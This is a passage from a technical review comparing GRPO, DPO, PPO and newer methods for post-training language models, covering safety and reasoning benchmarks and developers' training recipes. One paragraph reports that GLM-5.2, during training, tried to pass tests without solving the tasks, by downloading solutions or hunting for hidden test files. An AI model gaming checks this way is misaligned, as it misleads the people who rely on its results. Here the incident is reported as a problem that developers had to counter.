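Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, measured harmful answers more directly. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with both methods as baselines for a method of their own. Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier, judged answers to three sets of harmful prompts, and a second classifier counted refusals of harmless requests from XSTest. Lower is better in every column except the last, which averages accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks:

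| Training | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 4.5% | 38.4% | 0.4% | 76.1% |
| DPO | 31.9% | 2.9% | 34.9% | 2.0% | 78.9% |
| GRPO | 27.7% | 2.2% | 30.1% | 2.0% | 78.1% |

GRPO produced fewer harmful answers than DPO on all three sets without refusing more harmless requests. But both models still gave harmful answers to about three in ten HarmBench prompts, and GRPO's effect depended heavily on the starting model. It raised the share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 8.3% to 32.0% on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, and raised refusals of harmless requests from 0.4% to 25.6% on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. GRPO's four- or five-point lead over DPO on a single model is weak evidence because these changes are so much larger.

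Chen and colleagues blame GRPO's poor results on groups in which every answer is unsafe, since these give no training signal. Such groups are most common on the prompts where the policy most needs to change. If the policy answers a harmful request safely 5% of the time, only 34% of groups of eight answers will contain both safe and unsafe ones. In Chen and colleagues' preliminary runs, half of the groups contained only unsafe answers.

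The Beacon method has several parts, one of which trains the policy to imitate a safe reference answer. Adding this part raised the share of safe answers to harmful prompts from 24% to 50%. The full method cut harmful answers to 4.0% on HarmBench and 2.0% on WildJailbreak. GRPO's main weakness here was therefore a shortage of safe answers to reinforce. DPO's preference pairs can supply such answers, but DPO still did slightly worse than GRPO, so having them in the data is not always enough.

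Human annotators also checked the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, and their figures for GRPO were close to the classifiers'. But the published comparison does not include DPO, so it cannot show whether people would find GRPO's answers safer than DPO's. The other comparisons of GRPO with DPO described here also used automated scoring, by programs, reward models or judge models.

### Following a prompt that contradicts the model's memory

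In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) tested whether models follow evidence in the prompt and found that DPO did far better than GRPO. They chose 1,089 facts that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had learned, put a false version of each in the prompt, and counted how often the model gave the prompt's answer instead of the learned one. Answers that gave neither did not count.

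The starting model followed the prompt 55.8% of the time. Five GRPO variants raised this rate by 0.4 to 3.6 points, while DPO raised it by 8.7. Over four seeds, the best GRPO variant, which also used a prompt that stressed the evidence, gained an average of 1.7 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. DPO gained an average of 9.2 points over the same number of seeds. On ConFiQA, the dataset that supplied DPO's training pairs, DPO raised the rate from 58.6% to 96.4%. It also reached at least 94% on four other models with up to 7 billion parameters.

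Most of this gap reflects what each method was trained to do. DPO trained the model directly on pairs that favoured the answer given in the prompt. Four of the five GRPO variants trained on ordinary questions, where the prompt and the model's memory did not conflict, and their rewards did not target this behaviour. When GRPO was rewarded for answer quality, its score on those ordinary questions did rise, from 44.2 to 56.3, while DPO's stayed at 44.4.

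Only one GRPO variant was both trained on conflicting evidence and rewarded for giving the prompt's answer. It gained 0.8 points in a single run. This is the most informative comparison with DPO, though the methods used different amounts of data. GRPO ran for 200 steps, and DPO made three passes through 4,500 pairs.

A lack of contrast within groups may again be part of the explanation. On the training questions, 61% of GRPO's groups had almost no difference in reward. Gupta and Gupta first fine-tuned the model on 200 examples, which raised the share of groups containing the prompt's answer from 38% to 45%. But the share without a useful difference in reward stayed at about 62%, and further GRPO training added only 0.1 points. They cite other work in which GRPO improved the use of evidence with a reward designed for that purpose, and they limit their conclusion to the recipes they tested.

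Along with its gain, DPO lowered some models' scores on ordinary questions. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell from 56.6 to 53.6, and that of a similarly sized Llama model fell by 9.5 points.

### Written reasoning on models of four sizes

Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025) compared GRPO with DPO in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* and found that the better method changed with model size. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on school arithmetic from GSM8K and tested them on 200 questions. At 1.5 billion parameters, the DPO model answered 31.5% correctly and the GRPO model 25.0%, a gap that chance could explain. At 3 billion, accuracy fell to 16.5% with DPO and 5.5% with GRPO. At 7 billion, it was 72.0% with GRPO and 43.5% with DPO, and at 14 billion the two were about equally accurate.

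The 14-billion-parameter models differed more in their written reasoning. A judge model rated GRPO's reasoning 0.75 out of 1 and DPO's 0.58. On a second measure, which tests whether the reasoning logically implies a reference explanation, GRPO scored 0.49 and DPO 0.31.

Mohammadi and colleagues describe these as measures of faithfulness, meaning that the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer. Neither measure tests this directly, because a model could reach its answer by a shortcut and then write a coherent, correct explanation that scores well on both. The results are better evidence that GRPO improved the quality of the explanations than that it made them more faithful.

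GRPO trained for one epoch with rewards for format and correct answers, while DPO trained for three epochs on about 1,200 preference pairs. The researchers used one learning rate for both methods and all four model sizes, and they attribute the collapse at 3 billion parameters to unsuitable settings. If they are right, tuning may explain part of the apparent effect of model size.

### A statistics model whose developers dropped GRPO

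Zeng and Huang (2026), in *StatLLaMA*, adapted a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to statistics and tried both methods after supervised fine-tuning. They abandoned GRPO because they found it unstable and too sensitive to its settings. The two methods shared only one starting checkpoint, which gave these accuracies on school arithmetic, college-level statistics and science questions:

| Training from the shared checkpoint | GSM8K | AP Statistics | ARC |
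|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 39.7% | 40.4% |
| GRPO, first setting | 55.4% | 40.1% | 39.9% |
| GRPO, second setting | 54.0% | 40.4% | 39.9% |
| GRPO, third setting | 57.2% | 40.1% | 35.3% |
| DPO | 57.9% | 40.1% | 40.3% |

GRPO lost up to 4.5 points on GSM8K with two of the settings and 5 points on ARC with the third, so the complaint about instability has some basis. On the 287-question statistics test, the scores in all five rows differ by at most two questions. DPO did not improve the shared checkpoint much either, but it mostly preserved what the model could already do.

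Zeng and Huang also credit DPO with restoring general skills that fine-tuning had damaged. DPO raised GSM8K accuracy by about four points on two other checkpoints. They did not try GRPO on those checkpoints, and DPO's data included mathematics preference pairs that GRPO did not use. They tried only GRPO on a fourth checkpoint, and it slightly raised all three scores. Their results justify their choice of DPO for this project but do not show that GRPO is generally less stable.

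### Small models and unequal tuning

These comparisons used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and most used 8 billion or fewer. Small size probably puts GRPO at a disadvantage on hard tasks, because a small model rarely produces a right answer for GRPO to reinforce, while DPO can learn from a right answer written by a stronger model. GRPO may therefore work better on large models, which succeed more often, than these results suggest, but experiments on small models cannot show how much better.

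The searches by Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how much tuning alone can change the result. On BeaverTails, GRPO's peak gain ranged from 1.89 to 2.12 across settings, and DPO's from 0.51 to 1.69. A study that tried only one of these settings for each method could have found GRPO ahead by anywhere from 0.2 to 1.6. On TL;DR, such a study could have found either method ahead.

On BeaverTails, the researchers varied DPO's learning rate tenfold and GRPO's only 2.5-fold, so DPO's wider spread does not prove that it is harder to tune. DPO did best at the lowest learning rate and weakest penalty they tried on BeaverTails, and at the highest learning rate and strongest penalty they tried on TL;DR. Because these settings were at the edges of the search, a wider search might have found better ones and narrowed GRPO's lead.

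## What developers' training reports show

Developers describe the largest PPO, DPO and GRPO runs in the training reports they publish with their models. A report can show that a method worked at full scale within one recipe. It usually can't show that the method caused the result, because the developer also changed the data, the rewards and the starting model, and didn't repeat the full run with another algorithm. Scores from before and after a single training stage are more useful because they show what that stage added, though not whether a different algorithm would have added as much.

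The number of reports describing success with an algorithm is also weak evidence for it. Reports seldom include failed runs, and developers borrow one another's recipes, so several successes with the same algorithm are not independent tests of it.

### PPO and DPO before GRPO's rise

InstructGPT is the classic example of PPO on human preferences. After supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training, OpenAI ran PPO on about 31,000 prompts. Human labellers then preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3 had gone through neither fine-tuning nor PPO, so the result measures the effect of the whole pipeline rather than PPO alone.

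Meta's Llama 3, from July 2024, used DPO and no on-policy reinforcement learning. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe six rounds of training. In each round, the model wrote several answers to every prompt, a reward model picked the best for supervised fine-tuning, and DPO followed. Each new round started with the best models from the previous one, so the answers came from recent versions of the model. A later experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues suggests that fresh answers can matter more than the choice of loss.

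The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3, released that November, with length-averaged DPO on preference pairs and then PPO on tasks with checkable answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the preference stage contributed most to the model's conversational ability, while the short PPO stage improved core skills such as mathematics. Developers later used the same recipe for the OLMo 2 and SmolLM models.

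### From DeepSeekMath to DeepSeek-R1

The first reported results for GRPO compare DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model before and after GRPO training. The model scored 82.9% on GSM8K and 46.8% on MATH after supervised fine-tuning, and 88.2% and 51.7% after GRPO. The training questions resembled those two tests, but the score on CMATH, a Chinese test, also rose, from 84.6% to 88.8%. These figures show that GRPO improved the model, but not whether it works better than PPO, which DeepSeek did not run on the same model.

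DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025, improved much more. DeepSeek took the base version of its V3 model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and applied GRPO with rule-based rewards for correct answers and format. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Reinforcement learning was the only change between the two measurements, so it produced the gain. However, R1-Zero was a poor assistant. It mixed languages within an answer, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was only 24.7%.

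To make a usable model, DeepSeek built R1 in several stages. It fine-tuned the base model on filtered reasoning examples, ran GRPO on reasoning problems, and fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them general queries. The last stage was the mixed GRPO run with rule-based and preference rewards. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, two points above R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model rates the answers, it scored 87.6%, 63 points above R1-Zero. About 37 of those 63 points came from the stages before the last GRPO run, which included supervised fine-tuning.

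DeepSeek had already used GRPO for V3 in December 2024, but the method became famous with R1. Alibaba trained its larger Qwen3 models, and Xiaomi its MiMo 7B, in the same sequence of stages as R1, and Qwen says it used GSPO, its own variant of GRPO. None of these developers published a full-size run with PPO for comparison. In DeepSeek's small test, PPO nearly matched GRPO once $\lambda$ was 1, which is a reason to doubt that R1 depended on GRPO in particular.

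### Which developers name their algorithm

Open developers often name the algorithm for reasoning tasks and say less about preferences:

| Model | Training on preferences | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | PPO | none |
| Llama 3 (2024) | DPO | none |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | DPO with length averaging | PPO |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | GRPO, on an AI model's preferences | GRPO |
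| Olmo 3 (2025) | DPO | yes, after DPO |
| GLM-5 (2026) | reinforcement learning, algorithm not named | GRPO for reasoning |
| GLM-5.2 (2026) | not stated | PPO-style, for long agent tasks |

The table does not include the leading closed models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the developers of the most complex models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, have not released full details of their training. Lambert writes that the original ChatGPT was widely known to use a variant of PPO. Published reports do not show how much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's current training uses GRPO.

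*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) and Tsinghua University, gives an unusually full account of GRPO in a large model, one with 744 billion parameters. In the reasoning stage, which covered mathematics, science, code and tool use, Zhipu sampled 32 answers to each question and scored each one right or wrong. It kept the divisions by answer length and by the group's standard deviation, both of which Dr. GRPO removes. It adopted DAPO's upper clipping limit and dropped the KL penalty to speed up training, so this stage needed no reference policy. It also ignored any token whose probability differed by more than a factor of two between the generation software and the training software.

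Zhipu chose questions to suit the method, keeping problems that its previous model solved rarely or never but that stronger models could solve. It reports stable gains in all four domains, but no run using Dr. GRPO's formula or a value model for comparison. GLM-5 is therefore good evidence that the two divisions do not prevent success at this scale, but it provides no evidence that they help.

### Long attempts and uneven groups

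Zhipu stopped using GRPO for long agent tasks with GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. In these tasks, a model uses tools over many steps to finish a job such as debugging a large program. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the team switched to PPO because it had divided individual attempts into pieces and could not easily average them.

Uneven length causes problems even before anyone cuts an attempt up. If one attempt in 20 runs far longer than the rest, about a third of groups of eight will contain at least one long attempt, and the finished attempts in those groups must wait for it. If all training waits too, expensive processors sit idle. *Asynchronous* training avoids this by updating the policy while other attempts are still running, but the waiting attempts then go out of date. If seven attempts finish after 10 minutes and the eighth after 60,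 and the policy changes every five minutes, the seven will wait through ten updates before training uses them.

Such delays matter more as generation takes a larger share of the computing budget. In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. For Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from October 2026, it took more than 1.7 times as many. Lambert says much of this computing goes into generating attempts. GRPO's original selling point was that it avoided the extra computing resources a value model needs, but those resources are easier to justify when a value model reduces waiting.

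SemiAnalysis lists *compaction* among the techniques behind GLM-5.2's training. Compaction replaces the earlier part of an attempt with a short summary so that the model can continue without running out of room for text. Each stretch between summaries can then serve as a separate training example. This causes a problem because the average reward depends on whether attempts or stretches are counted. If one attempt succeeds in two stretches and earns a reward of 1, and another fails after six and earns 0, the average is 0.5 per attempt but 0.25 per stretch.

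Neither average is a good baseline for the later pieces. The model may have broken the program it was meant to repair before the sixth piece of the failed attempt begins. A value model can learn this from the summary, but a group's average cannot reflect it.

### SAO's single attempts

In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) describe Single-rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO), which they say Z.ai used for GLM-5.2. SAO samples one attempt per prompt and trains on it as soon as it ends, using a value model to supply the baseline. Hou and Li developed the method at Tsinghua University and during internships at Z.ai, so this is a developer's account of its own method.

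In asynchronous training, the policy may change several times during one attempt, and storing every version would take too much memory. SAO therefore records each token's probability when the model writes it. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the current policy's probability divided by the recorded one, and SAO maximises the average of

$$f(\rho_t)\,\hat{A}_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $f(\rho_t) = \rho_t$ inside a fixed interval and 0 outside it. For mathematics with tools, the interval ran from 0.7 to 6.

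SAO's clipping rule differs from PPO's mainly because it ignores the sign of the advantage. If a token in a failed attempt has become eight times as likely since sampling, PPO would sharply reduce its probability, while SAO leaves it out of the update because the sample is too outdated to trust. A token in a successful attempt that has become twice as likely would exceed DAPO's limit of 1.28, but SAO keeps it. Hou and colleagues call the clipping strict, and it does apply in both directions, but its limits are wide. GLM-5's agent training had already used two-sided clipping before Zhipu brought back the value model.

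The value model needed more changes. SAO updates it twice for every policy update so that its predictions keep up with the policy. Training all its weights produced very large gradients, mostly in the attention layers (which relate tokens to one another), so Hou and colleagues froze those layers. They also trained the value model on much more data before the policy began to learn. When computing advantages, SAO skips text that came from a tool, because the policy did not write it, and links the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next.

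### SAO's results against GRPO

The published comparison used Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, not GLM-5.2. On four mathematics benchmarks, where the model could run Python code, accuracy in percent was:

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT November 2025 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, before it collapsed | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 |
| GRPO with SAO's clipping | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 |
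| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 |

Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps. GRPO with SAO's clipping trained stably and performed about as well as SAO for roughly the first 400 steps, then fell behind. The clipping alone closed 65% to 80% of the gap between plain GRPO and SAO, depending on the benchmark.

A value model did not guarantee stability either, since VAPO, ByteDance's repaired version of PPO, collapsed after about 90 steps in the same asynchronous set-up. The evidence for SAO's value model is therefore the last four points or so in each column. Hou and colleagues averaged each score over 4 or 16 evaluations but report no repeated training runs, so the variation between training runs is unknown. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, the model scored 23.0% before training, 27.0% after GRPO with the same clipping, and 29.8% after SAO. The difference between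 GRPO and SAO is 14 problems.

Training on single attempts worked much worse without a value model. When Hou and colleagues used the average of the last eight rewards for each prompt as the baseline instead, the model reached only 79.8% on AIME 2025. With SAO's value model updated once per step instead of twice, it reached 95.0%. When all the value model's weights were trained, it reached 90.6%, although its BeyondAIME score hardly changed.

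Both methods used 128 attempts per update, which for GRPO meant eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. Based on Wei and colleagues' experiments, a value model should improve results on long tasks at this batch size and make no difference at much larger ones. The SAO comparison is consistent with this but did not test the larger sizes.

It also doesn't settle which method needs less compute. *Li²SAO* (2026) reports training times for a follow-up that starts with groups of eight and switches once to single attempts, before the answers grow long. On mathematical reasoning, the follow-up took 28.9 hours and GRPO took 51.5, but GRPO's time fell to 36.4 hours when the researchers moved two processors from training to generation. On a tool-use task, the follow-up took 33.1 hours and GRPO took 48.7, or 39.6 after the same move. On both tasks, moving the processors saved GRPO more time than the gap that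 remained between it and the follow-up.

One experiment in the SAO paper comes closer to preference training. Hou and colleagues had the model write in one of several styles while a judge model rewarded only good answers in the currently favoured style. They changed the favoured style during training to simulate a shift in users' tastes. SAO adapted faster than a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards, which kept reflecting the old taste for a while. The researchers did not include GRPO because it needs a group of answers to compare, and a user in such a setting typically reacts to only one. The preferences were simulated, though, and Hou and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not apply to preference training outside agent tasks, to smaller models or to shorter answers.

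### What changed with GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 was much better than GLM-5.1 at long coding tasks. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*, its score rose from 63.5% to 81% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 58.4% to 62.1% on SWE-bench Pro. It is unclear how much the new algorithm contributed, because no published run of GLM-5.2 changes only the algorithm. Zhipu also extended the model's context window to a million tokens, changed how it processes long texts, and concentrated training on long coding jobs.

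For the same reason, nobody can say whether the switch affected cheating. During training, GLM-5.2 tried more often than its predecessor to pass tests without solving the task, for example by downloading solutions from GitHub or searching for hidden test files. Zhipu added a rule-based filter and a judge model to catch this, and returned dummy data instead of the forbidden material so that the attempt could continue. More capable models may find more shortcuts, and a value model does not prevent cheating when the reward itself is wrong.

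### Specialists distilled into one model

In many 2026 recipes, developers train several specialists, for instance in mathematics, coding and web search, and then combine their skills in one model. The finished model no longer comes directly from a reinforcement-learning run. DeepSeek moved in this direction in two steps. For V3.2, in December 2025, it trained six specialists by reinforcement learning, fine-tuned a single model on their answers, and finished with one GRPO run over mixed tasks. For V4, in April 2026, it trained more than ten specialists and merged them by *on-policy distillation*.

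In on-policy distillation, the final model, called the student, writes its own answers. The specialist for that kind of task, the teacher, then supplies the probability it would have given each token. GLM-5 used earlier versions of itself as teachers in its final stage, to recover skills that later training had weakened, and replaced GRPO's advantage with

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

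If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +1.10. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −1.39. Every token gets its own signal without any comparison to other answers to the same prompt, so Zhipu cut the group size from 32 to 1. The average of this advantage over the student's answers is minus the student's KL divergence from the teacher. The whole objective is therefore a KL penalty, with the teacher in place of the reference policy.

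Lambert and Timbers give three reasons for the change. Reinforcement learning had become expensive, and training one model on mathematics, code and agent tasks together eventually improves one skill while weakening another. Specialists are cheap to make, and separate teams can train them in parallel. Researchers had also learned more about making on-policy distillation work. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash introduced distillation from several specialist teachers in January 2026. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 used nine. In the December lecture, Lambert adds OpenAI's latest GPT models to the list.

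When NVIDIA merged specialists, it found that teachers with very different training histories did not combine well, apparently because the student's answers were unlike the teachers' training data. Other developers used simpler recipes. Microsoft trained three specialists for MAI-Thinking-1, fine-tuned one model on their answers, and ended with more reinforcement learning. Kimi K2.5 went from supervised fine-tuning to a joint run on text and images.

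Developers can still use GRPO to train the specialists or, as in V3.2, to refine the merged model. But the finished model's benchmark score now also depends on the choice of specialists and the quality of the merging, so it is even harder to tell how much GRPO contributed.

### Preference training in 2026

Most leading open recipes no longer use DPO. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a podcast from June 2026, Timbers dates the change to DeepSeek-R1. Since then, developers have mostly put preferences into the reward for reinforcement learning, through a reward model or otherwise. Olmo 3, which both Timbers and Lambert worked on, is the main exception. It kept Tülu 3's order of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and drew its preference pairs from a larger and a smaller model of the same family.

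Lambert's explanation is that DPO helps most when a developer has fine-tuned a model on answers from other companies' models. Those answers often differ greatly from what the model would write itself, and DPO helps correct the resulting faults. Larger developers generate more of the data with their own models, so they have fewer such faults to correct. Lambert still expects DPO to give small teams a lot of improvement for little computation. This is an informed guess, as no developer has published a test of it.

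Timbers suspects that developers have dropped preference training partly because of fashion. The report on Nemotron 3 Super, an earlier NVIDIA model, describes a traditional stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback after the stages with checkable rewards, and Timbers says that this stage brought large gains. If so, other developers may have dropped preference training without testing it carefully.

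In GLM-5's preference stage, Zhipu combined fixed rules, reward models and judge models, because each fails differently. Rules are precise but cover few qualities. Reward models give consistent scores that a policy can learn to exploit, while judge models are harder to exploit but noisier. Zhipu also included answers by human experts, since training only on model-written text tended to make the style wordy and formulaic. *GLM-5* reports that the model ranked first among open models for text on LMArena, where people vote between answers. The votes show human approval of a model trained partly with GRPO, but they can't be credited to GRPO on preference data, because Zhipu does not name the algorithm used in this stage.

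Reference-free losses rarely appear in these reports. SimPO and ORPO are in none of the dozen or so recipes that Lambert and Timbers outline, but the outlines are brief and cover only prominent models, so other developers may well use these losses. The Tülu 3 team tried SimPO but did not adopt it.

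## Whether GRPO adds ability or concentrates existing ability

A model's score can rise after GRPO training either because the model has learned to solve new problems or because it more often gives right answers that it previously gave only occasionally. Researchers call the second change *sharpening*, because the policy concentrates its probability on fewer answers. If GRPO only sharpens, the starting model limits what training can achieve.

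### One attempt and many attempts

*Pass@1* is the chance that one sampled answer is right, averaged over all problems. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. For a problem that the policy solves with probability $p$, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$.

Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a test has six easier problems and four harder ones, and training makes the policy better at the easier ones and worse at the harder ones:

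| | Success rate, easier problems | Success rate, harder problems | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 10% | 28% | 93% |
| After training | 80% | 1% | 48% | 66% |

Most users want one good answer, so they would prefer the trained model. But GRPO can only reinforce correct answers that the policy samples, so a low pass@k also limits further training.

### Base models at large k

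*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began the dispute by comparing GRPO-trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

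To compare algorithms, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

All four algorithms more than doubled pass@1 without noticeably raising pass@256, so the pattern is not unique to GRPO. The loss after longer training is clearer, at about five points, but the table includes longer runs only for GRPO, so PPO might have lost as much.

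Adding a KL penalty toward a reference policy did not prevent the narrowing. In Yue and colleagues' test with $\beta = 0.001$, pass@1 was about the same as without the penalty, and pass@128 was much lower. This is surprising because the penalty is meant to preserve variety, but they tried only this one weak setting. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve.

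### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A model that guesses enough times will eventually hit the right answer. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) points out that random guessing on four-way multiple-choice questions gives a pass@16 of about 99%. Competition problems are harder to guess. Yue and colleagues also read solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems from the base model and 23 of 25 from the trained one.

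In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an answer as correct only if a judge model also accepted its reasoning. On this measure, the 32-billion-parameter DAPO model beat its base model at every $k$ up to 1,024. The measure is least reliable at large $k$, because a judge that sometimes accepts flawed reasoning has more chances to do so.

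Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely on average if correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does. The proof assumes large groups that contain both right and wrong answers, so it does not show that GRPO can discover reasoning the policy never samples. The same argument works for any method that compares an answer's reward with the average reward.

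### Four layers of error

*Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) divides a model's single-attempt errors into four layers, according to what would remove them. Lowering the *temperature*, which controls how random sampling is, from 1.0 to 0.6 removes the first layer. Taking the most common of 16 answers removes the second. In the third layer, a right answer is among the 16 but is not the most common. In the fourth, none of the 16 is right.

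Fan trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 150 steps on 8,086 problems from MATH, with eight answers per problem. On MATH-500, a 500-problem test set, the layers changed as follows:

| Layer | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Random sampling | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| 2. Right answer is the most common | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| 3. Right answer is in the minority | 15.6 | 16.8 |
| 4. Right answer never appears | 16.4 | 16.4 |
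| Total errors, in percent of answers | 61.2 | 48.6 |

Two thirds of the improvement came from the first layer, where a lower temperature would have had the same effect without training. At a temperature of 0.6, GRPO raised accuracy only from 51.5% to 55.7%. The growth in the third layer is much less certain because it amounts to six problems out of 500 in one run of a small model. On a harder set of competition problems, pass@16 fell from 56.7% to 53.7%, which is consistent with that growth.

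Two other models improved for reasons that had little to do with mathematics. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 9.4% to 63.4% on MATH-500 in 25 steps, mainly by stopping it from repeating itself. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained up to 5.5 points, but most of that gain disappeared when Fan made both the original and trained versions give an answer on reaching the length limit.

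### Why rewarding single answers concentrates them

Suppose a model cannot tell apart two kinds of problem, one whose answer is A (70% of problems) and one whose answer is B (30%). A policy that always answers A has a pass@1 of 70%, while one that samples A and B in those proportions gets $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$. Any method that maximises pass@1 therefore pushes the policy towards A, whether it uses a group average or a value model. Pass@16 is 70% for the policy that always answers A and almost 100% for the one that samples both. Once the policy stops sampling B, it also gets no more right answers to the problems whose answer is B, which it would need to learn to tell the two kinds apart.

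Fan expresses this as an identity. If $q(a)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $a$, and $a^*$ is the right answer, then

$$q(a^*) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(2q(a^*) - \sum_a q(a)^2\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a q(a)^2$$

The expression in brackets is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. On average, it is highest when the policy gives each answer as often as that answer is right. The last term is half the probability that two sampled answers agree, and it rises as the policy concentrates on any answer, right or wrong.

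GRPO still penalises a wrong answer when it is more common than the right one. If the policy gives the right answer 15% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time, Dr. GRPO's advantages are +0.85 for the right answer and −0.15 for the wrong one. The damage must therefore come from updates on other problems, which change the same weights. Fan shows this happening in a simulation but does not isolate it in a language model.

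The proposed remedy, Proper Scoring Policy Optimization (PSPO), lowers each answer's reward by the share of the other answers in the group that match it. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, five are identical and the other three all differ. Each of the five gets −4/7 and the rest get 0, so the policy moves away from its most common mistake, whereas under GRPO it would learn nothing from this group. PSPO phases out this penalty over the last fifth of training so that the policy can settle on its best answer.

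In one simulation by Fan, PSPO reached a pass@16 of 95.8%, compared with 86.6% for GRPO. At temperature 1.0, PSPO's pass@1 was slightly lower, at 75.4% compared with 76.9%. Fan designed the simulation so that the model learns to tell problems apart ten times more slowly than it learns general habits. Real models may not behave this way, and Fan's tests on large models are still under way. PSPO also needs answers that a program can sort into matching groups, so it is poorly suited to essays or advice.

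### What is specific to GRPO

Dividing by the standard deviation adds to the concentration. Fan splits GRPO's arcsine objective in the same way, and the part that does not depend on correctness then rewards an answer in proportion to $\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$ instead of $q$. For an answer that the policy gives 95% of the time, that is 4.4 instead of 0.95. These figures assume very large groups, and the small gap between GRPO and PPO in Yue and colleagues' experiment suggests that the effect is modest in practice.

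PPO would not do much better than GRPO on problems where every sampled answer is wrong, because neither method can reinforce a correct answer that is never sampled. An accurate value model would predict a reward close to zero on these problems, so PPO's advantages would also be close to zero.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined GRPO with fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions. In each of three rounds, they found problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on teacher solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran GRPO. Average pass@256 across five models rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary training with checkable rewards lowered it by 0.5. The teacher supplied the missing solutions, so this is not evidence that GRPO can find them alone.

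GRPO may also help little when a model very rarely succeeds. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), fewer than 2% of a Qwen3-8B model's attempts at a programming task succeeded. GRPO raised pass@64 only from 21.2% to 21.4%, and it raised the log-probability of wrong programs about three times as much as that of right ones.

Pass@k needs answers that are either right or wrong, so these studies provide little evidence about GRPO trained on human preferences. Concentration may also matter in that setting, since many requests have several good answers, but measuring it would require a different test.

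### Finishing within the token limit

Reasoning models often run out of tokens before they answer. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 published models trained by reinforcement learning with the reasoning models they started from, using eight attempts at each physics or mathematics problem. It divides each change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the token limit more often, being correct more often when finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts despite finishing each one.

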